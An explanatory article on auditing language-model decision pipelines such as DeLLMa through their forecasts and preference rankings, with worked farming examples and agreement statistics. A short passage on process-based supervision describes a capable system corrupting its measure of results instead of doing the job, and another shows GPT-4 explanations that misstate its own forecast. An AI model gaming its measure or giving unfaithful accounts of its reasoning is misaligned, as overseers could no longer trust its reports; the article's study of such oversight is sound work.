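# Human oversight of language-model decisions through their intermediate judgments

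## What are intermediate judgments, and what would it take to audit a decision by them?

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to written requests, including requests for advice on a decision. Some developers have the model produce its advice in fixed steps. It lists what might happen, estimates how likely each possibility is, and ranks the possible results by how well they would serve the user. Arithmetic or a final request to the model then produces the recommendation. Each readable output before the recommendation is an intermediate judgment. Human oversight through intermediate judgments means that a person checks these judgments as well as the recommendation, and corrects any errors before anyone acts.

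### A farmer's question

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) built one such system, *DeLLMa*, and tested it on farming and investment decisions. In one case, a California farmer with 10 acres must choose between apples and grapefruit to maximize next year's profit. The model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has long since replaced, receives a summary of a September 2021 US Department of Agriculture market report, along with average yields and prices in California.

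When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly, it recommended grapefruit. It multiplied yield by price and got $4,636 an acre for apples (19,000 pounds at $0.244) and $11,116.71 for grapefruit (457 boxes at $24.33). The grapefruit figure is about two dollars too low, which doesn't affect the recommendation. More importantly, GPT-4 assumed without saying so that next year's prices and yields would be like this year's. The market summary gave reason to doubt this. A winter storm in Texas and a citrus disease in Florida had cut the grapefruit supply, and the price had risen. Apples turned out to be the better choice given the prices and yields that followed.

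The researchers' system, which shares its name with the paper, chose apples. It also left more to read.

| | Direct answer | DeLLMa's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | Grapefruit | Apples |
| Scenarios | None; this year's figures stand in for next year's | Seasons that differ in climate, supply-chain trouble, and the price and yield of each fruit |
| Probabilities | None | Continued drought: very likely. Moderate supply disruptions: likely. Higher apple price: somewhat likely. Unchanged apple yield: likely. Higher grapefruit yield: unlikely |
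| Ranking | None | In first place: apples, in a season with continued drought, moderate disruptions, higher prices for both fruits, an unchanged apple yield and a higher grapefruit yield |

A grower could dispute some of the judgments in the right-hand column. In the top-ranked season, grapefruit gains in both price and yield, while apples gain only in price, and grapefruit started out more than twice as lucrative. By the figures GPT-4 was given, a farmer in that season would do better with grapefruit unless apple prices more than doubled. The scenarios give the direction of each change but not its size, so they don't show how apples would close the gap. The recommendation was right in hindsight, but at least one judgment behind it looks doubtful. The direct answer would not have given the grower a ranking to question.

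### The terms

A decision pipeline is a fixed sequence of model calls and calculations that ends in a recommended or executed choice. A model call is one request to the model and its reply. The actions are the options on offer, here planting apples or planting grapefruit. A scenario, which decision theorists call a state, is one way the unknown facts that affect the result could turn out. An action paired with a scenario makes an outcome, such as planting apples in a dry year. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is, and the scenario forecast is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the scenarios. A preference ranking orders the outcomes from best to worst for the user's goal. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an action is its average utility over the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities.

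Suppose, using invented numbers, that next season will be dry with probability 0.7 or wet with probability 0.3. Apples have a utility of 50 in a dry season and 60 in a wet one, while grapefruit has 30 and 90. The expected utility is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 = 53 for apples and 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 = 48 for grapefruit, so the pipeline recommends apples. Grapefruit would have the higher expected utility if the probability of a dry season were below 0.6. A farmer who puts that probability at 0.5 therefore has an objection that would change the recommendation, while one who puts it at 0.9 disagrees with the forecast just as much but would still plant apples.

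An intermediate judgment has a fixed form and makes one claim that a person can check. For example, a hydrologist can dispute "Continued drought: very likely" today, and next season's weather will test it. A chain of thought is free text that a model writes while it reasons, in which the same claim may be mixed with asides, changes of mind and unfinished calculations. The distinction is not sharp. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also ran a three-prompt chain-of-thought version, in which GPT-4 listed the unknown factors, attached likelihoods to them and then decided. Those likelihoods look just like the ones in the table, but no program calculates with them, and GPT-4 instead receives them back as text and writes down a choice.

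An explanation that the model writes after the decision is another kind of output. DeLLMa asks GPT-4 to name its preferred outcome, rank all the outcomes, and then explain itself in a single reply, but only the ranking enters the later calculation. When the choice was between apples and avocados, GPT-4 explained its top-ranked outcome by writing that the price and yield of avocados "are expected to increase". In its own forecast for that choice, GPT-4 had called a rise in avocado yield "unlikely" and a fall "likely". The top-ranked outcome stipulated a good avocado year, and GPT-4 wrote about that stipulation as if it were a prediction. Someone who read only the explanation would be misled about what the model had forecast.

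### Decision analysis

People developed this way of splitting up a choice for their own use, decades before language models. Ronald Howard of Stanford coined the name "decision analysis" in 1966, according to *Introduction to Decision Analysis* (Parnell and Bresnick, 2013). Two years later, in the first book on the subject, Howard Raiffa of Harvard defined it as an approach to choosing under uncertainty in line with one's "personal basic judgments and preferences". Raiffa used "judgments" to mean beliefs about what will happen and "preferences" to mean views about what is worth having. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence recommends much the same discipline to analysts, which it calls decomposition (breaking the problem into parts) and externalization (writing the parts down).

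Judgments of fact and judgments of value are separated because different evidence bears on each. Rainfall records can settle an argument about drought, but not about how much a year's loss would matter to a farmer. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, an article in *Psychological Science*, argues that failing to separate fact from value has led to wasted knowledge and unnecessary dispute in social policy.

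A pipeline does not achieve this separation automatically. Its ranking should reflect how good each outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. But GPT-4's explanation for putting apples first in the grapefruit case cited how likely the drought and the supply disruptions were. If the ranking followed that reasoning, probability was counted twice, once when the system drew its scenarios from the forecast and again when GPT-4 ranked them.

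Early decision analysts also had to find out whether the judgments they collected were any good. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that he, his colleague Robert Schlaifer and their students gathered probabilities, many from engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts were willing to answer, which sceptics had doubted, but they were overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it only about a third of the time. The analysts learned to ask for the same quantity in two ways and to openly point out any inconsistency to the expert. A developer can do the same with a model, although a human expert can also explain where a number came from and be held accountable for it later.

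Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, describes what an audit of this kind can achieve. A British manufacturer's best-selling product had nearly killed a user, but the board had rejected any change to its design during 11 months of presentations. Phillips and the managers drew up a decision tree, a diagram of the options, the uncertain events that might follow and the profit at the end of each path. Several board members disputed its probabilities and financial values, so the company ran a sensitivity analysis, recalculating the result with the disputed figures changed. The old product came out ahead only if three of the changes applied together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new product at that meeting, although its members still disagreed about the inputs.

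Decision analysts also distinguish a good decision from a good outcome. Parnell and Bresnick call a decision good if it fits the decision maker's preferences, alternatives and assessment of the uncertainties. Luck can still give a good decision a bad outcome, or a bad decision a good one. By that standard, the later apple prices do not show that DeLLMa's recommendation was good, and someone would have to examine the judgments behind it to find out.

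### Supervising the process

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) applies a similar preference for sound procedure to the design of AI systems. Ought, an organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, calls a system process-based if it breaks the task down in a way people can understand and its reasoning steps are directly supervised. An outcome-based system is optimised as a whole, with supervision of the final results. For example, an outcome-based adviser on business decisions learns which trades, product launches and hires brought good returns. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly.

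Ought gives two reasons for preferring the process-based version. First, in long-range policy or planning, results arrive too late or too rarely to learn from. Second, a capable system that tries to score well on a measure of results may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the job. The idea is older than the essay. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky credits it mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Since 2025 it has also been called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

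The same essay warns that readable steps may not mean what they appear to mean. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a component that looks like a model of the world. But training adjusts all of its components together to maximise reward, so that component need not represent anything a person would recognise. A farming pipeline trained end to end on profit could have the same problem. It would still print "dry season: 0.7", but 0.7 would be whatever number led to high profits, not necessarily the probability of a dry season.

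Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any single measure, and that end-to-end systems displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* provides some evidence on the other side. It found that a model trained to score solutions was much more reliable when its training used feedback on individual steps, though OpenAI did not know how far the result would carry beyond mathematics. DeLLMa avoids the simplest form of this problem because Liu and colleagues prompt an existing model instead of training one, which leaves the supervision to whoever uses the system.

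### Four conditions

Liu and colleagues define human auditability as the ability to explain decisions and verify decision-making quality. Their argument is that the structure provides it, because a user can look at the forecasts and utilities and identify why the model chose as it did. That is plausible as far as it goes, but a user who has read a forecast has not yet verified it, and may have no way to act on a mistake. Auditability in a fuller sense is the degree to which a person can see, check and correct what a decision rests on. It requires four things:

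1. The judgments are visible and recorded. The farmer today, or an inspector next year, can find the forecast and the ranking that the system used for this recommendation.
2. The decision depends on them, a property that researchers call faithfulness. Where the last step is arithmetic, the recommendation follows from the numbers by construction. The numbers may still have another source than the one on display. GPT-4 might, for instance, rank apples highly because the market report speaks well of them, whatever the scenario contains.
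3. People can tell good judgments from bad. "Unchanged apple yield: likely" gives an orchard manager something to work with and may mean little to an investor.
4. A correction changes the decision. In the invented example, lowering the probability of a dry season from 0.7 to 0.5 should move the recommendation to grapefruit. It will not if the software saves the edit without recalculating, or if a later model call goes back to the market report and estimates the probability afresh.

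In Liu and colleagues' own evaluation, people marked which of two outcomes they preferred, and the researchers counted how often the model's preference matched. An agreement rate like this is not direct evidence about any of the four conditions. Because the researchers gave the annotators the outcomes, the rate cannot establish whether a working system would keep them and show them to its users. People can agree with a ranking that has no influence on the choice. They can also agree with a bad ranking if they and the model have read the same misleading report, so a researcher has to show people errors to learn whether they notice them. And nobody in an agreement study corrects a judgment to see whether the recommendation changes.

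Agreeing on all the judgments does not always settle the decision. In the example with invented numbers, the farmer might value a wet season with grapefruit at 120, while the model values it at 90. They would still rank all four outcomes in the same order and accept the same probabilities. But the farmer's expected utility would be 57 for grapefruit and 53 for apples, so the farmer should plant grapefruit, while the pipeline recommends apples.

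If people who share the user's goal keep rejecting the model's preferences, the ranking is probably a poor stand-in for that goal, so agreement is worth checking before anyone relies on the ranking. But an audit doesn't require agreement. The directors in Phillips's case never agreed on the figures, yet they could check the decision because someone changed the disputed numbers and showed them the result.

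## How does a pipeline turn forecasts and preference rankings into a decision?

Suppose a farmer must choose between avocados and grapes, and drought will continue with probability 0.8. In this invented example, avocados have a utility of 2 in a drought and 9 otherwise, while grapes have utilities of 4 and 5. The expected utility is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4 for avocados and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2 for grapes, so a pipeline would recommend grapes. It would recommend avocados if the probability of drought were below two thirds.

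Anyone can check that arithmetic, but it is harder to check where the numbers came from. In DeLLMa, GPT-4 writes phrases such as "very likely" and ranks outcomes by preference, and ordinary code converts both into the numbers used in the calculation. The developers chose how the conversion works, and some of those choices can change the recommendation even if the farmer agrees with everything GPT-4 wrote.

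### From phrases to probabilities

In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the user supplies a goal, a list of actions and some background, such as a market report. The model names *k* factors that could affect the result and gives each factor *l* possible values. A scenario consists of one value for every factor, so there are *l*ᵏ scenarios. A choice between two fruits has six factors: the climate, supply-chain disruption, and the change in price and yield of each fruit. With three values each, that makes 3⁶ = 729 scenarios. For all seven fruits in the study, there are 16 factors and about 43 million scenarios.

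A reader can look through the factors and notice that some are missing, such as labour costs. That is a serious omission for a farmer who wants to maximize profit, and GPT-4 called higher labour costs "very likely" when it answered a similar question by chain of thought. The reader can't see why these factors were chosen, because the printed prompt for the crop forecast already names all 16 and GPT-4 only fills in their values and likelihoods.

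GPT-4 labels each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Even with seven fruits this takes only 48 labels, which a person could read in a few minutes. A lookup table then turns each label into a number, and the code normalises the numbers for each factor by dividing each one by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

Liu and colleagues do not print their lookup table. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, do print one for a similar system: "very likely" is 100%, "likely" 80%, "somewhat likely" 60%, "somewhat unlikely" 40%, "unlikely" 20% and "very unlikely" 0%. Here is what those numbers would do to one of GPT-4's forecasts:

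| Climate next season | GPT-4's label | Number from the table | After normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued drought | Very likely | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Mild improvement | Somewhat likely | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Significant improvement | Unlikely | 0.2 | 0.11 |

A farmer who reads "very likely" probably has something well above 56% in mind. In the invented example, this difference changes the decision, because grapes win at 0.8 but avocados win by 5.1 to 4.4 at 0.56. So a farmer can agree with the label and still disagree with the number the code uses. Developers could easily fix this by showing the normalised probability next to the label.

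The code multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's parts to get the probability of the whole scenario. This is correct only if the factors are independent, which Liu and colleagues assume to keep the computation simple. The assumption is strange for farming, because it means that continued drought has no bearing on the harvest and a short harvest has no bearing on the price. One scenario in a sample prompt combines a significant improvement in the climate with falling yields for both apples and avocados.

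GPT-4 called both a rise in the avocado price and a fall in the avocado yield "likely". With the table above, each has a probability of 0.5 after normalisation, so the code multiplies them and gives the combination a probability of 0.25. A grower who thinks that short harvests drive prices up might put it close to 0.5, about twice as high. Other growers may disagree, because Mexican imports dominate the US avocado market and a poor Californian harvest may not move the price much. Since the labels don't show the joint forecast, the first grower could accept every label and still reject that forecast.

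There are too many scenarios to evaluate them all, so the code draws a random sample from the forecast. The main tests used 64 scenarios and paired each with every available action, so that the code compares all the crops over the same seasons. Likely scenarios appear more often in the sample, so a plain average replaces the weighted sum in the invented example.

The recommendation depends partly on which scenarios the code happens to draw. If it drew only 16 seasons for the invented example, there would be about an 8% chance of drawing so few droughts that it recommended avocados. With 64 seasons, the chance is below 1%. These risks are small, but they are larger when the options are closer, as they often are in real choices. An auditor who wants to reproduce a recommendation also needs to know which scenarios the code drew.

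### From rankings to utilities

The code shuffles the outcomes and sends them to GPT-4 in batches of 32. GPT-4 ranks each batch by returning a list of outcome numbers. Consecutive batches share a quarter of their outcomes in the crop tests and half in the stock tests, which links the separate rankings. A choice among four fruits takes ten model calls and about forty times as much text as a direct question.

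People could inspect all of this, but few would want to, because a single ranking of 32 outcomes contains 496 pairwise preferences (32 × 31 / 2). The version called DeLLMa-Pairs uses all of them, while DeLLMa-Top1 uses only the 31 that place the top outcome above another. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeLLMa-Top1 may work better when the model's top choice is reliable but the rest of its ranking is close to arbitrary.

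A ranking gives the order of the outcomes without saying how much better one is than the next, and expected utility requires amounts. To get them, DeLLMa uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outcomes *i* and *j* have utilities *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ, the probability that the judge prefers *i* is

P(*i* over *j*) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / (exp(*u*ᵢ) + exp(*u*ⱼ)).

This is the two-option case of a more general rule. According to the documentation of scorio, a software library for ranking, an option's chance of selection is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. Here the strength is exp(*u*). If two outcomes have equal utility, each wins half the time. An outcome whose utility is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose utility is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. A program searches for the utilities that make the model's actual preferences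 as probable as possible.

The resulting utilities have no unit, and the gaps between them are hard to interpret. The gaps reflect how consistently the model ranks one outcome above another, not how much more money the farmer would make. If GPT-4 always ranks a season that earns $5,000 more above the alternative, and always does the same for a season that earns only $100 more, the two sets of comparisons look identical.

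A single ranking never contradicts itself, so moving the utilities further apart always improves the fit, and no set of utilities fits best. The software has to stop at some point or penalise large values, and that choice affects the gaps between utilities. Overlapping batches help only where the model ranks the same outcomes inconsistently. Readers have to look in the code to find out how the gaps arose. Yet the gaps can decide the recommendation even when everyone agrees on the order, as with the farmer who valued a wet season with grapefruit more highly than the model did.

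A goal like the farmer's may not need rankings. If the scenarios gave amounts ("avocado price up 15%, yield down 10%"), code could compute the revenue in dollars, and a grower could dispute that figure. DeLLMa's scenarios give only the direction of each change, so someone has to judge how the changes add up. Rankings seem more useful for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as weighing income against the risk of losing the farm.

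In the last step, which is the easiest to audit, code averages each action's utilities over the sampled scenarios and picks the action with the highest average. Using code here matters because a language model can score the options correctly and still choose the wrong one. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency-room problem in which a model correctly scored two strategies at 1.26 and 1.17, then chose the one with 1.17.

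### The forecast in the ranking prompt

The explanation GPT-4 gave for ranking apples first in the grapefruit case included how likely the season was, which may be partly due to the prompt's wording. The prompt that Liu and colleagues use to get the ranking includes GPT-4's forecast, label by label. It also tells GPT-4 to recommend one of the outcomes to the farmer, which makes little sense because a farmer can choose a crop but not the weather. Given those instructions, a model might well rank an excellent season lower because it is unlikely.

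The resulting double counting can reverse a decision. If the probability of drought in the invented example is changed to 0.6, avocados should win by 4.8 to 4.4. But if the model has already scaled each utility by the probability of its scenario, weighting the scenarios again in the code has the same effect as raising the drought probability to 0.69, and grapes win. A reader might still find each intermediate judgment sensible, because the forecast is reasonable and a ranking that favours likely seasons feels prudent.

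GPT-4's explanations suggest that something like this happens. In one printed case, the choice is between avocados and grapes, and avocados turned out to be right. GPT-4's top-ranked outcome was avocados in a season with continued drought, minor supply-chain disruptions, higher prices for both fruits, a lower avocado yield and an unchanged grape yield. In its explanation, GPT-4 first cited "the increase in avocado yield despite the continued drought". In the next sentence it wrote that the avocado yield decreases, then argued that the high price per ton makes up for this. It also described the price rise as "likely" and the lower yield as "somewhat likely", although both were given in the scenario it was supposed to be judging.

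The argument about price is weak too. Avocados sold for $2,430 a ton and grapes for $908, but an acre produced 2.4 times as many tons of grapes as avocados. GPT-4's price comparison left out this difference in yield.

The mistake in GPT-4's explanation did not directly affect the decision, because the explanation does not enter the calculation. GPT-4 may have misread the scenario when it ranked the outcomes, or it may have ranked them sensibly and then explained the ranking incorrectly. It is hard to know what an auditor should conclude, because the output fits both possibilities.

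DeLLMa's correct recommendation doesn't settle the question either, because avocados were the better choice even on the current year's figures. Yield times price comes to $6,974 an acre for avocados and $6,283 for grapes. When asked directly, GPT-4 recommended grapes because, it said, their higher yield made them more profitable per acre, which is false by the numbers in its prompt. DeLLMa fixed this error, but multiplying yield by price would also have fixed it.

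A developer could test for the leak by removing the forecast from the ranking prompt and checking whether the rankings change. The ranking does not need the forecast, because every scenario already specifies what happens.

### How often the recommendations were right

Liu and colleagues compared the model's preferences with people's and its forecasts with events, but their main results concern the final choices. They built 120 crop problems by taking every combination of two or more of seven fruits. The right answer was the fruit with the highest revenue (price times yield) in the following year, although the farmer in the prompt asks about profit. Another 120 problems involved seven stocks. The model saw 24 monthly prices for each stock and had to pick one to buy on 1 December 2023 and sell on 29 December.

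The comparison methods were a direct question, a majority vote over five direct answers, and the three-prompt chain of thought. The majority vote added little because GPT-4 usually gave the same answer all five times. With many options, these methods often did worse than random guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 following the tone of the market report instead of reasoning about what might change.

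At its best, DeLLMa with GPT-4 chose correctly in 73.3% of the crop problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. When given the questions directly, o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, got 33.3% and 35.0%. Random guessing would get about 30% of the crop problems. The costs were similar, at $0.09 to $0.37 per problem for DeLLMa and $0.21 for o1-preview. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are not a guide to how current models would do.

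The gap is weaker evidence than it appears because the 120 crop problems are not independent. They all concern the same year, so a single ordering of seven fruits determines every answer. Someone who knew only which fruit did best that year would get at least 63 of the 120 right, and someone who knew the top two in order would get at least 94, or 78%. A score of 73.3% could come from being right about two or three fruits in one season. The stock problems have the same weakness, since they all cover one month.

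Later results give some reason to worry about this. Chen and colleagues tested a rival system, DecisionFlow, on the same problems. In DecisionFlow, the model lists the attributes that matter for each option, scores and weights them, and drops the minor ones. The system then picks the option with the highest total. They took DeLLMa's GPT-4 scores from published results and also reported scores for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model.

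| Correct choices | GPT-4, crops | GPT-4, stocks | GPT-4o, crops | GPT-4o, stocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 27.5% | 27.5% | 50.8% | 26.7% |
| Chain of thought | 38.3% | 23.3% | 56.7% | 24.2% |
| DeLLMa-Pairs | 70.0% | 61.7% | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| DeLLMa-Top1 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 44.2% | 26.7% |
| DecisionFlow | 74.5% | 65.6% | 76.7% | 64.7% |

On the crop problems, DeLLMa-Pairs did far better than asking directly with GPT-4, but far worse with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result comes from researchers with a competing method, who had less reason to get the best out of DeLLMa. The test is also prone to swings this large, because a change in how a model rates one leading fruit can add or remove dozens of correct answers at once. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, got 60% of the stock problems right when asked directly, against 26.7% for GPT-4o. Llama probably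 happened to favour one or two stocks that rose that December, rather than being better at choosing stocks.

In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, performance also varied with the model. With 16 sampled scenarios per action, DeLLMa got 60.0% of the crop problems right with GPT-4, 47.5% with Google's Gemini 1.5 and 40.8% with Anthropic's Claude 3.

Decisions that unfold over time, such as when a farmer can plant now and decide about irrigation in July, are a further difficulty. *PlanU* (2025), which presents another competing method, reports a test of DeLLMa with a small model, Mistral-7B, on a version of the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld in which moves have uncertain results. DeLLMa beat chain of thought on two-step tasks but got much worse as the number of steps grew. This is not surprising, because the test treated each whole plan as one choice and DeLLMa has no way to react to what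 happens along the way.

### BIRD and LAMDA

BIRD also starts from factors, but it uses them to estimate a probability for the answer itself. If a planner is deciding whether to build a charging station at a site, for example, the model writes ten sentences for each answer, describing situations that would favour it. The model then summarises these sentences into factors with possible values and drops any factor that makes no difference, such as the colour of the vehicles.

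The system then draws 128 combinations of factor values, and the model rates each one in words, using the scale from the table above with "neutral" added at 50%. From these ratings a program works out one probability for each factor value: how likely the answer "build" would be if that value were all anyone knew. If the values that apply at a site have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the combined probability is

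*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ / (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)).

Suppose a busy road and a good grid connection each have a probability of 0.75. Together they give 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.9. A planner who thinks the road is irrelevant can set its probability to 0.5 by hand, and the result drops to 0.75. The correction is certain to affect the result because no later model call can override it. It also applies to every other site with a busy road, so the planner only has to make it once.

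Some problems are harder to see. For each new site, the model decides which factor values the description implies. If it misreads the description, BIRD applies good numbers to the wrong facts. The numbers are also a compromise between 128 ratings, so the model may never have made a judgment that matches the one shown. Like DeLLMa, BIRD also assumes that the factors are independent.

Feng and colleagues tested the probabilities on 350 pairs of conditions that favoured the same answer, and asked crowdworkers which condition favoured it more, or whether both favoured it equally. BIRD scored 0.59 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.29 for GPT-4 with chain of thought and 0.33 for guessing. GPT-4 scored low partly because it had to rate each condition without seeing the other. When it could compare the two side by side, it scored 0.54.

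The gains in actual choices were much smaller. With Llama-3.1, BIRD beat chain of thought by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points on three sets of reasoning problems. With the older Llama-2, it did worse than chain of thought on two of the three, by 2.8 and 4.8 points. These figures exclude problems that BIRD could not connect to any of its factors.

The larger difference from DeLLMa is that BIRD has no utilities and picks whichever answer is more probable. That works for a question like "which of these happened first?", but in the charging-station example the question is whether the government should build. No later event can show whether a probability of 0.9 for "should build" was right. The number mixes predictions about traffic with a view about what is worth paying for, and a planner who disagrees with it can't easily tell which of the two is the problem.

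*LAMDA*, an article in *Decision Analysis*, presents a workflow in which the model reads a description of a problem and drafts an influence diagram, a chart of the decisions, uncertain events and values at stake, with arrows showing which depend on which. The workflow then checks the draft and has the model redo the parts that fail. On a new set of typical decision problems, this led to better decisions than the models made alone or with chain of thought. The researchers also applied the workflow to discussions among disease-control experts about a hypothetical pandemic, and describe the resulting diagram as subject to human review and refinement.

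For the farmer, such a diagram could have an arrow from drought to avocado yield and another from yield to price. DeLLMa's independence assumption leaves out these connections, and a grower could spot a missing arrow without knowing any probability theory. But the arrows also add probabilities to check. If yield depends on the climate and each has three possible values, there are nine probabilities for yield instead of three.

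## How far do people and models agree on preference rankings, and how is that measured?

DeLLMa's utilities come entirely from the model's rankings, so Liu and colleagues checked whether people would rank outcomes the same way. They showed annotators two outcomes at a time, for example apples in a dry season with higher prices and grapefruit in a mild season with lower ones. The annotator marked 1 or 2 for the better outcome, or 0 for "uncertain". The agreement rate, meaning the share of pairs on which two judges gave the same answer, was 70.4% between people and GPT-4, 69.6% for Gemini 1.5 and 65.3% for Claude 3. Two annotators who marked the same list agreed on 77.5% of pairs. Liu and colleagues call the agreement with the models strong and the rate between annotators "on par" with it.

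The researchers shuffled the order of the outcomes within each pair, and the two annotators who marked the same list did not see the model's preferences. Other experiments show that both precautions matter. But the annotators were the paper's authors, who knew how the system worked and may have thought about the problem the way they had designed the system to. A fruit grower might have answered differently.

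The paper also doesn't report the number of pairs, so readers can't compute a confidence interval, the range of plausible true rates. The smallest sample that could give 77.5% is 40 pairs (31 of 40). With that sample, the true rate could plausibly be between about 62% and 88%.

### Agreement beyond luck

Two people who mark 1 or 2 by tossing coins will agree on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

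κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The chance rate depends on how often each judge uses each label. For example, two inspectors who each pass 90% of crates at random will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, and their kappa is 0. In DeLLMa's study, the shuffling should make labels 1 and 2 about equally common, so if nobody marked "uncertain", the chance rate is 50%. Kappa with people is then (0.704 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.41 for GPT-4, 0.39 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.31 for Claude 3, compared with 0.55 between annotators.

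Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for easy questions. If one outcome has a higher price and a higher yield than another for the same fruit, almost anyone will prefer it. A crude rule such as "take the outcome with more price rises" might also score well above 50%. Liu and colleagues don't report how such a rule would do, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.41 reflects skill at weighing one consideration against another.

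Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, but it works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skip items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also treat labels as ordered, which would suit DeLLMa's labels because "uncertain" falls between 1 and 2.

For comparison, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports alpha between people on 20 sets of human judgments. It was 0.88 on CIFAR-10H, where people label images, and 0.28 on MultiPref, where they say which of two responses they prefer. On most of the data sets about preferences between AI outputs, it was below 0.2. By that standard, DeLLMa's annotators agreed unusually well, probably partly because they all worked from the same stated goal, the farmer's profit.

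### Are the two rates on par?

The gap between 77.5% and 70.4% is 7.1 percentage points. If Liu and colleagues used separate sets of pairs for the two comparisons, each set would need about 290 pairs for a gap of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With fewer pairs, the gap could be due to chance, but that wouldn't show that the rates are equal, because a real difference can fail to reach significance in a small sample.

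Converting agreement into accuracy makes it easier to see what the gap would mean if it is real. Assume that every pair has one right answer, that nobody marks "uncertain", that both annotators are right with the same probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.775.

This simplifies to *a*² − *a* + 0.1125 = 0, and the solution above one half is *a* = 0.87. Now let *g* be the probability that GPT-4 is right, and assume that its errors are independent of the annotators' errors too. Then

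*ag* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*) = 0.704,

which gives *g* = 0.78. So the annotators are wrong on about 13% of pairs and GPT-4 on about 22%, or 1.7 times as often. "On par" seems a generous description of that. The rate between annotators isn't a ceiling either. Under these assumptions, a model that was always right would agree with an annotator on 87% of pairs.

The claim could still hold once the "uncertain" label is taken into account. GPT-4's rankings have no ties, so it can never match a person who marks a pair "uncertain". Two annotators can both use the label and count as agreeing. If people marked 10% of pairs "uncertain" and Liu and colleagues counted those as mismatches with GPT-4, then GPT-4 matched people on 78% of the remaining pairs. Liu and colleagues don't report how often annotators used the label or how they treated it when comparing people with the models.

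The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. The annotators and GPT-4 may have made the same mistakes, for instance by giving too much weight to a price rise and too little to a fall in yield. Suppose everyone gives the same wrong answer on 10% of pairs and errs independently on the rest. The same agreement rates would then imply that the annotators are wrong on 23% of pairs and GPT-4 on 33%.

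Or many pairs may have no single right answer. The scenarios don't give the size of each change, so two sensible people could disagree about whether a higher price makes up for a lower yield. If 45% of pairs were like this, and people chose at random on those and made no mistakes on the rest, two people would still agree on only 77.5% of all pairs.

| Assumption | Annotators wrong | GPT-4 wrong |
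| --- | --- | --- |
| One right answer, independent errors | 13% | 22% |
| One right answer, same mistake by everyone on 10% of pairs | 23% | 33% |
| Two acceptable answers on 45% of pairs, annotators never wrong | 0% | 7% |

All three rows fit the published rates exactly, so more pairs of the same kind would not show whether the model's error rate is closer to 7% or 33%. An auditor would treat a model very differently depending on which of those rates it had.

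Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish forced choice, where a rater picks one answer, from a response set, where the rater ticks every answer that seems reasonable. They prove that forced choices don't in general reveal the response sets behind them. For example, a rater who can defend both answers and a rater who can defend only the first may both choose the first. They recommend giving raters an option for "both are reasonable". DeLLMa's "uncertain" option comes close, but it doesn't distinguish annotators who think two outcomes are equally good from those who can't work out which is better.

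This can change which model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues used existing ratings of toxic comments to compare five models as content filters. The original raters had a combined option, "not toxic or hard to say". If 30% of the raters who chose it would also have accepted "toxic", the usual agreement rate favors Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose filtering decisions match people's 55% of the time, over Mistral Small, whose decisions match 84% of the time. If the share is 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the better choice. The 30% is an assumption, so the result mostly shows how much can depend on whether raters would have accepted both answers, which the original researchers didn't ask.

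### From pairs to a choice

A person and a model can agree on most pairs in a ranking and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a grower ranks five crops for a season whose conditions are known, and a model produces the same ranking with the top two swapped. They agree on nine of the ten pairs but would choose different crops to plant.

Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, doesn't reflect this. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, on a scale from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Swapping the bottom two crops also gives 0.8 but would not affect the grower. For a full DeLLMa batch of 32 outcomes, swapping the top two leaves 495 of the 496 pairs in the same order.

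A single swap matters less in DeLLMa than in this example because the code averages utilities over many seasons. Averaging tends to cancel out random errors, but not errors that consistently favour one crop. The agreement rate counts both kinds equally.

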